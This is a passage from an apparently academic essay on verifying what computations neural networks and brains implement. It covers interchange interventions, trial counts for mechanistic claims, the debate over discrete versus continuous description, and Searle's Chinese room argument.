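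Two strategies that researchers use on larger networks failed to give a unique result when tested on a small network that computes XOR. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers by itself, and then interpret its units as logic gates. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for its variables. Both algorithms tested this way scored 100%, each in several places in the network.

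It is easy to see how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and answers 1 if y = h1 − 2h2 is positive:

| Input | h1 | h2 | y | h1 read as OR | h1 read as XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations of the network fit all four inputs. If we count h1 values of both 1 and 2 as "true", then h1 is OR, h2 is AND, and the network uses them to compute whether at least one input is 1 but not both. If we count only 1 as "true", then h1 already holds the final answer and the output copies it.

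We can distinguish the two interpretations by running the network on (0, 1) but copying h1 from its run on (1, 1). Then h1 is 2, h2 is 0, and y is 2, so the answer is 1. The first interpretation predicts this, because OR is true and AND is false. The second predicts 0, because the XOR of (1, 1) is 0. Interventions therefore rule out some explanations that observation allows, but they still left more than one explanation for the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained.

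How much this matters depends on whether the remaining explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behavior at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or different places in the network. Naming different places doesn't seem enough to make explanations incompatible. A network that computes a variable in one layer and copies it to the next holds it in both, and an explanation that names either layer is correct. A network might also compute the answer twice, in different places. The problem is more serious when the explanations predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, because then at most one can be right.

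A circuit can also pass the circuit test when the intact network relies on other units, because researchers run the circuit after removing everything else. Passing shows that the circuit can do the task, but not that it normally does so in the intact network.

### How many trials a claim needs

In a larger network nobody can test every swap, so even the score of a fixed map is an estimate. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many trials a claim about a mechanism requires. They look for a rule for deciding when to assert the claim, with an error probability of at most α whatever the true mechanism is.

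Suppose the claim is true. Some other mechanisms would make it false, and each of them predicts certain probabilities for what the experiment records. The claim is hardest to establish against the false alternative whose predictions are closest to the truth. He and colleagues measure its distance as

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_a, P′_a).

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a, and P_a and P′_a are the probabilities of its outcomes under the true mechanism and under θ′. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence against θ′ from one trial, measured as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The experimenter chooses the shares w_a to maximize the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out.

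If D* is zero, no number of trials will do, because some false alternative predicts what the truth predicts, or comes as close to it as we like. If D* is positive, any rule that is certain to reach the right verdict eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05, the numerator is log 20, or about 3.0. If D* is 0.01, the experimenter needs about 300 trials.

If the claim is that swapping a group of units works more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%, D* is about 0.01 and the exact minimum is 293 trials. The rule that He and colleagues propose, which also has to find the right group among 42 candidates, took a median of about 1,280. If the true rate is only 90.5%, the minimum rises to about 21,000 trials, and their rule took about 84,000. When the true rate is near the threshold, the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between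 them, so a gap one eighth as large requires about 70 times as many trials.

Researchers often skip this and read the result directly off a batch of prompts. He and colleagues simulated that practice with claims that were false by half a percentage point, using models for which they knew the exact rates. The false claims passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because the experimenter tests many groups of units and reports the best, which favors groups that score well by chance.

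### Two networks that no input can tell apart

He et al. give a concrete example in which D* is zero. They built two small networks with the same input-output behavior but different values of φ, or integrated information. φ measures how far a system's cause-effect structure exceeds that of its parts, and integrated information theory identifies it with consciousness. He et al. ask only whether an experiment could determine φ, not whether the theory is true.

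The first network has four units. At each step, every unit computes the parity of the other three (whether an odd number of them are on) and occasionally makes an error. The input is the first unit's state, and the output is the same unit's state two steps later. Over those two steps, the first unit's original bit enters the calculation three times, and each other unit's bit enters twice. Pairs of the same bit cancel, so without errors the output would equal the input. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the two match about 57.8% of the time.

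The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. After two copies, the bit is right if both copies were correct or both were wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², or about 57.8% again. But φ is 0.28 bits for the first network and 0 for the chain. No number of trials that set the input and read the output after two steps can distinguish the two networks. Every recurrent network has a chain-like counterpart of this kind for any chosen delay. The unfolding argument about consciousness relies on this fact.

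Recording a single unit in the middle is enough to separate the two with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four. The outputs match only at the tested delay, so reading them after one or three steps would also reveal a difference. But when the researchers left one of four parity units unrecorded, the same one-step data were compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to measure φ in a brain, where most neurons go unrecorded.

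Even complete recordings can be inadequate if a tiny change in the system can make the measured quantity jump. φ is the total damage done by the cut through the system that does the least damage per severed connection. A tiny change in one unit's reliability can change which cut that is, and in one network this drops φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. A network just on the high side of such a jump may exceed a threshold of half a bit by a wide margin, but showing this can take an enormous number of trials, because they must distinguish it from an almost identical network that falls below the threshold.

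### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. None of the networks makes mistakes. The researchers used interchange interventions partway through a sequence to find the smallest group of units whose replacement makes the network continue, in more than 90% of cases, as if it had read a different sequence. The group has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

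Networks with identical performance can therefore differ in how many units carry the answer. All 30 might still use the same algorithm, keeping a running parity but spreading it over more or fewer units. The size of the smallest sufficient group also depends on the success rate chosen as the cutoff. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the smallest sufficient group for a name task like the one above contains three attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. That group succeeds 90.5% of the time, so a cutoff of 95% would require a fourth head.

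The researchers tested the method where nobody knew the answers in advance by auditing seven open models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The models completed sentences with names, recalled capital cities and answered multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, the researchers recorded a claim, such as "three heads are enough", and a forecast of how many swaps they would need to establish it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims. The number of swaps ranged from 32 to about 45,000 and fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. Every group of heads they certified also passed on a separate set of prompts. The other three claims could still be true, because a failure to certify is only a lack of evidence.

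These are claims that something exists, so one good example is enough to establish them. Ruling out alternatives takes many more tests. For one model with 336 heads, 100 swaps established that three heads were enough for recalling capitals. Showing that no single head was enough took another 800 swaps, and showing that no pair was enough took about 114,000, because there are 56,280 pairs. Even then, the researchers had established only the size of the smallest group, not whether other groups of three would work equally well.

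Sometimes only one answer passes the test. He and colleagues tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point, and in each version exactly one pair passed the 90% mark. Finding that pair shows where the information about the name passes through. Méloux and colleagues found more than one answer in their tiny networks, but they also wanted to know which logical steps the network takes.

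Better statistics would not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised either. In the circuit audits, the researchers swapped whole heads and trained no alignment map. If they had used a flexible map on an untrained network, they could have correctly certified that its swaps succeed more than 90% of the time, but they would have learned little about the network.

### Limiting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem does not apply to them, since a rotation cannot assign activations to each mixed pair separately. Their accuracy also better reflects what the network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end.

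Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the idea that networks store information linearly, but they admit that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a rotation may perform some of the computation. And if we permit only linear maps because we believe networks store variables linearly, it would be circular to use the success of those maps as our main evidence for that belief.

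Some variables may not be stored in a linear subspace, as Csordás and colleagues showed with networks trained to repeat sequences. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, so a researcher can still swap the whole day at once. But a rule that forbids all curved maps would miss cases like the sequence-repeating networks, and we cannot tell in advance how common such cases are.

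Another response is to allow any map but penalize complexity. This is close to the earlier proposal that a mapping to a rock should be too simple to do the computing itself. The Pythia results give the idea some support. An eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, whereas maps with one or two layers reached 100% only after the model had trained for some time. Training evidently made the variable easier to extract, which a graph of accuracy against complexity would show but a single score does not.

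The difficulty is deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a rotation scores 93% and a two-layer map scores 100%, the theory of causal abstraction gives no basis for choosing between them. The same question arose in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising examples. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled on an answer. Comparing each score with the score from an untrained network, as the original equality study did, avoids part of the problem.

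### Whether the match holds for new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept even strange translations as real implementations, and think the choice between translations is best studied together with prediction and generalisation. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps us predict or control the network.

This gives a good reason to dismiss the map in the XOR table. We built it by looking up the output the algorithm should give for each mixed pair and choosing activations to match. The table would have no entries for a fifth input, and we would have to work out the algorithm's outputs before we could add them. Such a map cannot predict anything, because it contains only outputs we already knew. Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as relying on an extreme form of overfitting.

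The researchers also tested the map on new names. In the main tests with language models, the prompts used to find the map differed from those used to score it, but they shared the same names. When the researchers scored the map on different names, accuracy fell to a low level. The map apparently relied on the particular names used in the search instead of a general way to find the variable. Someone who had really located the variable for "the giver is the second person named" should be able to change it whatever the people are called.

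Testing on new cases is therefore a stronger check than a high score on familiar ones, but it is unclear how new the cases must be. The flexible maps generalised to new prompts with familiar names, including in models that had never learned the task, so a researcher who tested only those prompts would have accepted the maps. Researchers have to decide which differences between cases should not matter, and that depends on the proposed algorithm. Names should not matter for this algorithm, but they would for one that treated common and rare names differently.

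A map might also generalise for the wrong reason. An untrained network can pass on nearly everything about its input, and if the map is an invertible neural network with enough layers and training examples, it could learn the rule about givers and receivers from that information. It would then correctly predict the results of swaps for any names, but the rule would be in the map, just as Chrisley's description of the steel ball contained the program the ball was supposed to be running. To detect this, a researcher can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and score both maps on new names. If the untrained copy's map scores as well as the trained network's, the map has probably learned the task.

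## Whether a system needs both a discrete and a continuous description

An alignment map links a discrete variable, such as whether the giver is the first or second person named, to activations that vary continuously. The counter's mapping likewise links discrete values to continuous voltages. Several scientists have argued that some systems need both kinds of description because neither can replace the other. Others think a fine enough discrete description leaves out nothing that matters.

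### Two distinctions

Whether a system's states vary continuously is a separate question from whether we can understand it part by part. People in this debate often treat these as one question, contrasting a discrete description that divides a system into parts with a continuous, holistic one.

An analog computer can reproduce the motion of a weight bouncing on a spring with some friction. It uses an adding amplifier and two integrators, which are circuits whose output rises at a rate set by their input. The amplifier computes the acceleration from the position and velocity. One integrator turns acceleration into velocity, the other turns velocity into position, and both results feed back into the amplifier. Every voltage varies continuously, yet the machine is easy to separate into parts and test. An engineer can unplug an integrator, feed it a steady 1 volt, and check that its output rises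 at the right rate.

A trained network whose units output only 0 or 1 has finitely many states, so in principle someone could write out its whole transition table. But it might store a yes-or-no variable in whether two units agree, with 0, 0 and 1, 1 meaning "yes" and the other two combinations meaning "no". If each unit is on half the time for both values of the variable, recording one unit gives no information about it. If the network spreads its variables over hundreds of units like this, we could know the value of every unit and still not understand what any part does.

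| | Easy to divide into parts | Hard to divide into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | The counter made of two flip-flops | A trained network with binary units |
| Continuous | An analog computer made of integrators | A soap film on a bent wire frame, whose height at each point depends on the whole frame |

Whether a system appears to have separate parts can also depend on which variables we choose. The equality network seemed impossible to divide until researchers rotated its activations and found two clear parts. So evidence that a brain is continuous isn't evidence that it is holistic, and a failure to find parts may only mean that nobody has found the right variables.

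### Pattee's epistemic cut

The physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee gave one of the best-known arguments that we need both discrete and continuous descriptions. *The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) begins with Karl Pearson's 1892 question of what distinguishes living from lifeless things if both are made of moving particles. Pattee's answer depends on symbols, and he counts genes as symbols.

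Physical laws depend on rates, but the rules that symbols follow do not. A dropped stone can't pause halfway down, and its position a second from now depends on its speed and acceleration. A sum has the same answer whether someone spends a second or a week on it, and a gene specifies the same sequence of amino acids however quickly the cell reads it. Pattee adds that stored symbols need alternative states of equal energy, so that the laws of physics do not favor one message over another.

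Measurement and control connect the discrete and continuous descriptions. Measurement turns a physical state into a symbol, as when someone writes down a temperature, and control turns a symbol into a physical state, as when a gene directs the building of a protein. Both need structures such as latches, logic gates and enzymes, which Pattee calls non-integrable constraints. A coin rolling on a table is under a constraint of this kind. It cannot slide sideways, but by rolling and turning it can reach any position, facing in any direction. A switch similarly leaves several paths open, so a stored symbol can select one.

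The epistemic cut is Pattee's term for the separation between something that measures or controls and the thing it measures or controls. He argues that we cannot remove this cut, using a regress from John von Neumann. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature of some water. We can treat the two as one physical system and apply the laws of physics to it. But we can't predict anything from those laws until we know the system's starting conditions, and we need another instrument to measure those. If we include that instrument in the system, we need a third. Pattee concludes that the laws can describe the thermometer's behavior in complete detail, but not its function as a measuring device.

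He denies that this is dualism. In his view, we need the cut to talk about knowledge at all, but it is not a gap in nature. He also warns that computers encourage the mistaken view that symbols are independent of matter, because a computer's switches constrain it so tightly that users can ignore the physics.

The regress shows that someone who uses physical laws to make predictions must get the starting conditions from somewhere else, but not that a discrete device's behavior can't be derived from the laws. The laws for the water and thermometer together imply that the mercury will stand higher when the water is warmer. The laws for the counter's circuit, together with the mapping from voltages to numbers, imply that 1 leads to 2. The mapping doesn't follow from the laws, and neither does a reason to treat the height of the mercury as a record. Pattee's argument is therefore strongest as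 a claim about function and labels, where it resembles the earlier problem of whether a gate computes AND or OR.

### Complementarity

In an earlier paper, *The measurement problem in physics, computation, and brain theories* (1992), Pattee calls the two modes of description complementary, a term that Niels Bohr introduced into quantum theory. beim Graben and Atmanspacher explain that two descriptions are complementary if they exclude each other but a full account needs both. The usual example is a particle's position and momentum, since no experiment can determine both exactly. In Pattee's two modes, the laws are continuous, depend on rates, and work equally well backwards in time, while the rules for symbols are discrete, independent of rates, and often irreversible.

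For a computer, however, the discrete and continuous descriptions are compatible. Cariani (2001) points out in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain* that we can describe a digital computer with differential equations or as a finite-state automaton. The table for the counter listed its voltages beside its numbers. Irreversibility doesn't make the two descriptions conflict either. Resetting a flip-flop erases its bit, but the exact physical state still depends on what the bit was, because the reset leaves slightly different patterns of heat in the surroundings. The mapping ignores this heat, so a reversible process looks irreversible when we describe it in bits.

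Pattee also notes that physicists haven't settled when a quantum measurement is complete. Complementarity may be more fundamental in quantum measurement, but testing a counter doesn't require settling that question.

A more modest view is that discrete and continuous descriptions apply to different processes in the same system. Cariani suggests seeing a cell as discrete genetic switches directing continuous chemistry. Ahissar, Polani and Ahissar (2024) divide the brain's exchanges similarly, calling those with the physical world analog and those with other brains digital. If these accounts are right, the system as a whole needs both descriptions, but this doesn't imply that any single process does.

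### Rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky's argument in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) concerns a single process. He treats neural networks as continuous systems. They typically have activity spread over many units where a traditional program has one symbol. They satisfy many "soft" constraints at once, each of which others can outweigh, and the result can look as if the network were following a strict rule.

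Suppose a network chooses between "a" and "an". When a word begins with a vowel sound, sixty units each add 0.1 in favor of "an", and other features of a typical word add up to 1 against it, for a total of 5. If the network picks "an" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)), it picks "an" 99.3% of the time. Removing any five of the sixty units lowers this only to 98.9%. But for "hour", which begins with a vowel sound but starts with a consonant letter, the other features might add up to 4 against "an". The total would then be 2, and the network would pick "an" only 88% of the time.

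"Use 'an' before a vowel sound" describes this network well, though no part of it contains the rule. We can predict from the weights, but not from the rule, that errors will be common for "hour". In *Connectionist Reduction of Rule Interpretation* (1987), Smolensky similarly claims that higher-level descriptions of the brain are good approximations. On this view, the rule is useful, but explaining when and why it fails requires the continuous description.

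Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defend the traditional view that thinking requires symbols that combine into structures, as words combine into sentences. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which makes sense if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents their argument as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it cannot explain much of thinking. If its representations are structured, the network merely implements a symbol system, and describing its units adds nothing to psychology, much as describing transistors adds nothing to an account of a sorting program.

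Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that researchers had already made many attempts to build networks with structured representations, so structure cannot be what divides the two sides. This avoids the first half of the dilemma but not the charge that such networks merely implement symbolic rules. Whether "merely" is fair depends on how closely the rules fit the system's behavior. The counter's rule predicts every number it will show, so a user can ignore the voltages, but the rule for "an" leaves a pattern of errors unexplained, and a psychologist needs the weights to explain it.

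Researchers can now measure this fit by intervening on trained networks. In the equality network, a symbolic algorithm predicted the effect of almost every swap in the first layer. But an accurate description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds needs both a rough quantity and an exact digit.

### Continuous computation

MacLennan (1994) treats continuous computation as a form of computation from which discrete symbols can emerge. Smolensky's opponents sometimes assume instead that the continuous description must be the physical one and the discrete description the computational one. The analog computer for the spring helps show why MacLennan's view is reasonable. Its equation is just as abstract as a program, since voltages, water levels or rotating shafts could all satisfy it. The machine's voltages only have to match the equation within some tolerance.

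This machine does not fit either of Pattee's modes. Its engineer can make it run a thousand times faster than the spring by changing the components, so the computation does not depend on a particular speed. But it does depend on relative rates, because slowing only one of its two integrators would give the wrong motion. A digital program, by contrast, can wait for any length of time between steps without changing the answer.

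### Whether noise makes the brain discrete

Eliasmith (2000) argues in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?* that a discrete description is enough at the level of neurons. Like many in the debate, he uses "analog" to mean continuous and "digital" to mean discrete. For him, a system is discrete only relative to a chosen step. With a step of one second, it is discrete in time if we can set a stopwatch so that the system changes only at or very near whole seconds. With a step of one volt, it is discrete in state if it settles only at or very near whole numbers of volts. A system can therefore be discrete in time and continuous in state, or the reverse.

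Neurons send signals in spikes, brief pulses of about 70 millivolts. Eliasmith considers them discrete in state because a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. The timing of spikes is harder to classify, because if the exact interval between two spikes mattered, recording it would take infinitely many digits.

To measure how much the timing can convey, researchers divide time into short bins and note whether each contains a spike. If a neuron fires r times a second on average and each bin lasts Δt seconds, the most information that a spike can carry is about

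log₂(e / (r · Δt)) bits

when the bins are short. At 10 spikes a second, this is about 8.1 bits with bins of one millisecond and 14.7 bits with bins of ten microseconds. Each halving of the bins adds one more bit, so without noise there would be no limit.

Neurons are noisy. Spikes arrive a few microseconds early or late after travelling 10 centimetres along a nerve fibre, and the junctions between neurons often fail to pass a spike on. Eliasmith cites experiments by Fred Rieke and colleagues in which the efficiency of the neural code peaked with time bins of 0.4 milliseconds, when a spike carried about 3 bits, and fell with finer bins. He concludes that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of about one millisecond. He says the slide rule, a favorite example of people who think the brain is analog, is discrete too. The rule slides smoothly, but if a user can distinguish about 1,000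 positions on its scale, each reading gives at most about 10 bits.

This is a good reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who claimed that digital machines may be severely limited because they can only approximate functions of real numbers. Because of noise, neurons can only approximate them too. But the argument does not show that the brain meets Eliasmith's own definition of discreteness, because noise limits how finely we need to describe a neuron's signals without sorting them into steps. Neurons have no common clock, and spikes can occur at any moment, so no setting of the stopwatch puts them all near whole milliseconds. The bins would work just as well if we moved them all by a third of a millisecond. The counter's circuit, by contrast, pushes every voltage back into one of two bands.

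Eliasmith also assumes that spikes carry all the information that matters to thinking. He argues that hormones may change how neurons use information, but could not remove the noise. In *Computer Modelling and Natural Phenomena*, Longo (2003) argues that attention to spikes has distracted researchers from the continuous chemistry around the spikes. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons, he says, do not spike. Biologists have since recorded spikes in some of them, but many others signal with graded voltages. Eliasmith's point about noise also applies to these neurons, but his point about all-or-nothing spikes does not.

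### Small differences that grow

A small difference that noise makes useless for carrying a message may still have large effects. Longo's example is the double pendulum, a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. If someone releases it twice from what seems to be the same position, the two motions soon differ widely, because initial differences too small to measure grow. A computer simulation started twice with the same numbers follows the same path both times, because it rounds the same way at every step.

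Longo also gives a simpler example, the logistic map:

x_(n+1) = 4x_n(1 − x_n), where x is between 0 and 1.

The system is discrete in time but continuous in state. A small error doubles on average at every step, so an error of 10^−14 grows to about 0.01 after forty steps and spans the whole range a few steps later. Longo reports that two computer calculations, rounded to 14 and 15 decimal places, disagree completely after about 40 steps. Each extra decimal place delays the disagreement by only about three steps, so no fixed precision is enough for a long run.

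Suppose we describe the map with two states, "low" for values below 0.5 and "high" for the rest. The value 0.1 leads to 0.36, which is low, but 0.3 leads to 0.84, which is high. Both started low, so the current state doesn't determine the next one. This is the same failure as in the counter with a bad joint. No deterministic rule will fit however we divide the range into a finite number of intervals, because the map stretches most small intervals until they overlap several others.

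A probabilistic rule does fit. Over a long run, "low" is followed by "low" half the time and by "high" half the time, like tosses of a fair coin. So a discrete description of a chaotic system can give the right frequencies but not the individual path. A continuous description doesn't help much with the path either, because nobody can measure the starting point exactly.

Chaos therefore limits Eliasmith's argument without refuting it. If small differences in spike timing sometimes grow into different decisions, a description in steps of a millisecond could miss the difference that led to a particular decision, yet still include every difference that neurons can use to send messages. How much thinking depends on such growth is an empirical question. Eliasmith cites evidence that neurons respond similarly, though not identically, to similar signals, which suggests that their responses are less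 unstable than the pendulum's motion.

According to the shadowing lemma, every rounded calculation in some chaotic systems stays close to some exact path, though usually one with a slightly different starting point. A simulation can therefore be realistic without being a prediction. But Longo stresses that a computer can't follow every exact path we might choose. In some other systems, rounded calculations don't necessarily stay close to any exact path.

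Longo makes the stronger claim that the pendulum is a natural process no computer could compute. He imagines setting it to two whole-number angles, recording the positions after 60 seconds, and extending the results to a function on all whole numbers. He says this function is provably not computable, but leaves the details as an exercise. Sensitivity to the starting position is not enough to prove this. The logistic map is just as sensitive, yet a computer can calculate its value after 1,000 steps from an exact starting fraction if it keeps enough digits. The physical pendulum is unpredictable because we do not know its exact starting position, and this does not make its motion impossible to compute.

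### Levels in machines and in brains

Engineers separate the discrete level of a digital computer from its physics by using voltage bands and a clock. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, argues that explaining the brain at distinct levels rests on an analogy with such engineered systems. This is a problem for Marr's three levels (task, algorithm and physical realisation) if nothing in the brain separates them.

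Pillow (2024) also discusses the criticism that Marr's levels aren't separate in biological systems. He adds that starting from the task led Marr to algorithms for vision that proved to be dead ends. Researchers who started from neural recordings discovered things that no analysis of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the three levels and point out that algorithms aren't limited to the kind that digital computers run. An algorithm for the brain could therefore be continuous.

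Eliasmith uses SOAR, the psychologist Allen Newell's model of the mind, as an example of how a level of description can fail. SOAR applies one rule every 10 milliseconds. Some rules only register whether a light is on, while others check several conditions about a problem before acting. Eliasmith sees little reason to think a brain would take the same time over both. Newell chose the number of rules per step to match human performance on certain tasks, but the timing becomes unrealistic on others. A processor's clock makes different operations fit the same period, but Newell's model needs some other reason for its steps to be equal.

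Chirimuuta has also argued that the brain is too complex for one general theory of how it produces thought. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* asks why complexity alone should rule out such a theory. The objection is fair, because a gas contains far more molecules than a brain has neurons, and its pressure still obeys a simple law. A simple description works when the details it leaves out average away instead of changing what happens next. Engineers design computers so that these details average away. Evolution may have done the same in parts of the brain, since animals also benefit from reliable signals, but researchers have to check this for each part and each proposed level of description.

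### What follows for verification

Edelman (2008) argues that minds are both dynamical, because they are physical, and symbolic, because they compute. By this reasoning a pocket calculator also needs both descriptions, so the claim is true but weak. Smolensky's argument is stronger because it identifies a pattern of errors that the rules alone cannot explain. Researchers can still derive the rules from the weights as approximations, but not the reverse, since many different networks follow the same rule equally well.

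Only Pattee's argument gives reason to think that we cannot derive the discrete description from the continuous one, and it succeeds for the symbols' function but not for how they change. An engineer can still verify the system by stating the mapping between the two descriptions and testing whether the physical changes match the rule for the symbols. If the descriptions excluded each other, as position and momentum do, no experiment could compare them this way.

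What a tester can establish still depends on the system:

| System | Which abstract description fits | What a tester can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The counter | A discrete rule, with extremely rare errors | Every transition |
| The network that chooses "a" or "an" | A discrete rule with exceptions | How often the rule holds for a given kind of word |
| The analog computer | A continuous equation | Agreement within a stated tolerance, for a stated time |
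| The logistic map | A discrete rule with probabilities | Long-run frequencies, or a limited number of steps from a known start |

A claim that a neural circuit "follows a rule" could belong in any of these rows. To make it testable, a neuroscientist has to state which activity stands for which symbol, how many exceptions the rule allows, and how long its predictions should hold.

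## Whether running the right program is enough for understanding

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a machine might run a program that answers questions about stories as well as a person does, yet not understand a word of them. If he is right, tests showing that the machine runs the program don't show that it understands the stories. Ten years later he added that which program a machine runs depends on how people interpret the machine, an argument that, unlike his first, depends on what implementation is.

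### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this isn't stated in the story, because it held general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story and also explained how people understand stories. Searle calls this view strong AI.

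Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the characters he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what they are about. Searle concludes that running the program isn't sufficient for understanding, because a computer that runs it has nothing that he lacks.

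A stricter criterion for implementation doesn't answer this argument. The person in the room deliberately follows each rule, whatever the input, so he runs the program by any reasonable standard. Searle was even willing to grant the loosest standard. "Since everything is a digital computer, brains are too," he wrote, and he thought this made no difference to what brains understand.

### Whether symbols are in the physics

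In the 1990 address that contains the claim about the wall and WordStar, Searle said that he had missed a separate problem ten years earlier. He had assumed that a computer manipulates symbols, and had asked only whether the symbols mean anything to it. Now he denied that being a symbol is a physical property. He argued that a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one, whereas we can recognise a carburettor by its physical effects, whatever metal it is made of. He repeated the argument almost word for word in a 1992 book.

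Searle compares computations with chairs. We might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who sit on it. Similarly, he accepts that we might find a pattern of brain events with the same structure as a running text editor. He denies that the brain would therefore be running the text editor, because running a program also requires someone to interpret the pattern.

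This argument depends on the criterion for implementation. If the right causal structure is enough, as Chalmers holds, then we find the computation by finding the pattern and the transitions that would have occurred from other states. If implementation requires a user, Searle has a good case, unless some part of the brain can count as the user. He thinks cognitive scientists often assume such a user without saying so. For example, Marr says that vision produces a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads it.

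One answer is that other parts of the brain read it, meaning that their behavior depends on it, as the twos flip-flop in the counter depends on the ones flip-flop. Searle would say that this describes causes, not symbols. The reply, which Ma and Kanai's transistor example illustrates, is that observers choose the labels for the states but not what the states cause.

Even if Searle's later argument succeeds, it doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, because he makes an exception for people who consciously follow rules. In his view, they carry out the program without an outside observer having to interpret them that way.

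### What runs the program in the room

The systems reply to the Chinese room is that the man is only one part of what runs the program, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't. The theory of implementation supports the first of these claims. Under Chalmers's definition, each component of the program's state needs its own physical part, and most of those parts are marks on paper. The man acts as the processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands a story by itself.

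Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a person's heart is a pump although the person isn't. The memorised program would be a subsystem of the man that depends on particular traces in his memory, and whether it understands Chinese is a separate question from whether he does.

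Searle also says, correctly, that the reply gives no independent reason to think that the system understands. The reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, but anyone who credits the system with understanding still has to argue for it. Searle adds that if processing information were enough, his stomach would understand things too, since it also runs many programs. This is a problem only for people who think that running any program is enough for understanding, which Chalmers doesn't think.

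The example may also mislead us about scale. Alpaca, the language model with seven billion parameters, needs about 14 billion multiplications and additions to produce a word or part of a word. A man who did one per second would take over 400 years. Our intuition that nothing in the room understands comes from imagining someone with a few sheets of paper, and we have little reason to trust that intuition for a process this large.

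### Recipes and cakes

Searle often argues that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't sufficient for content, so no program is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers replies that a program is only an abstract specification of causal organisation, whereas its implementation is a physical system in which states cause other states. Similarly, a recipe is only a text and isn't sweet, but someone who follows it can still produce something sweet.

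This is a good reply to the short argument, but not to the Chinese room, where Searle imagines someone actually carrying out the program, with all the causes and effects that involves. He could also point out that following a recipe's steps with sand doesn't produce a cake. A recipe specifies its ingredients, but a program doesn't specify what the machine should be made of.

Searle thinks the material matters for minds as well. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes to run a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes have the brain's formal structure but lack its power to produce understanding. He allows that something other than neurons might have this power, as Martians might think with a different chemistry, but says that a program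 alone can't produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm can't get anyone wet.

Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal organisation as one in the air. But he argues that learning and belief are organizational invariants, because what makes something a belief is largely its causes and effects. If understanding a story is like this, the water pipes might understand it. If understanding also requires a certain kind of conscious experience, Chalmers needs a further argument that experience depends only on organisation.

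### When an internal state represents something

Searle says that a computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything". Many philosophers reply that an internal state gets its content from its causal role (what produces it and what it does). Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for representation, which one of them, Jacqueline Harding, summarised in 2023. A state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

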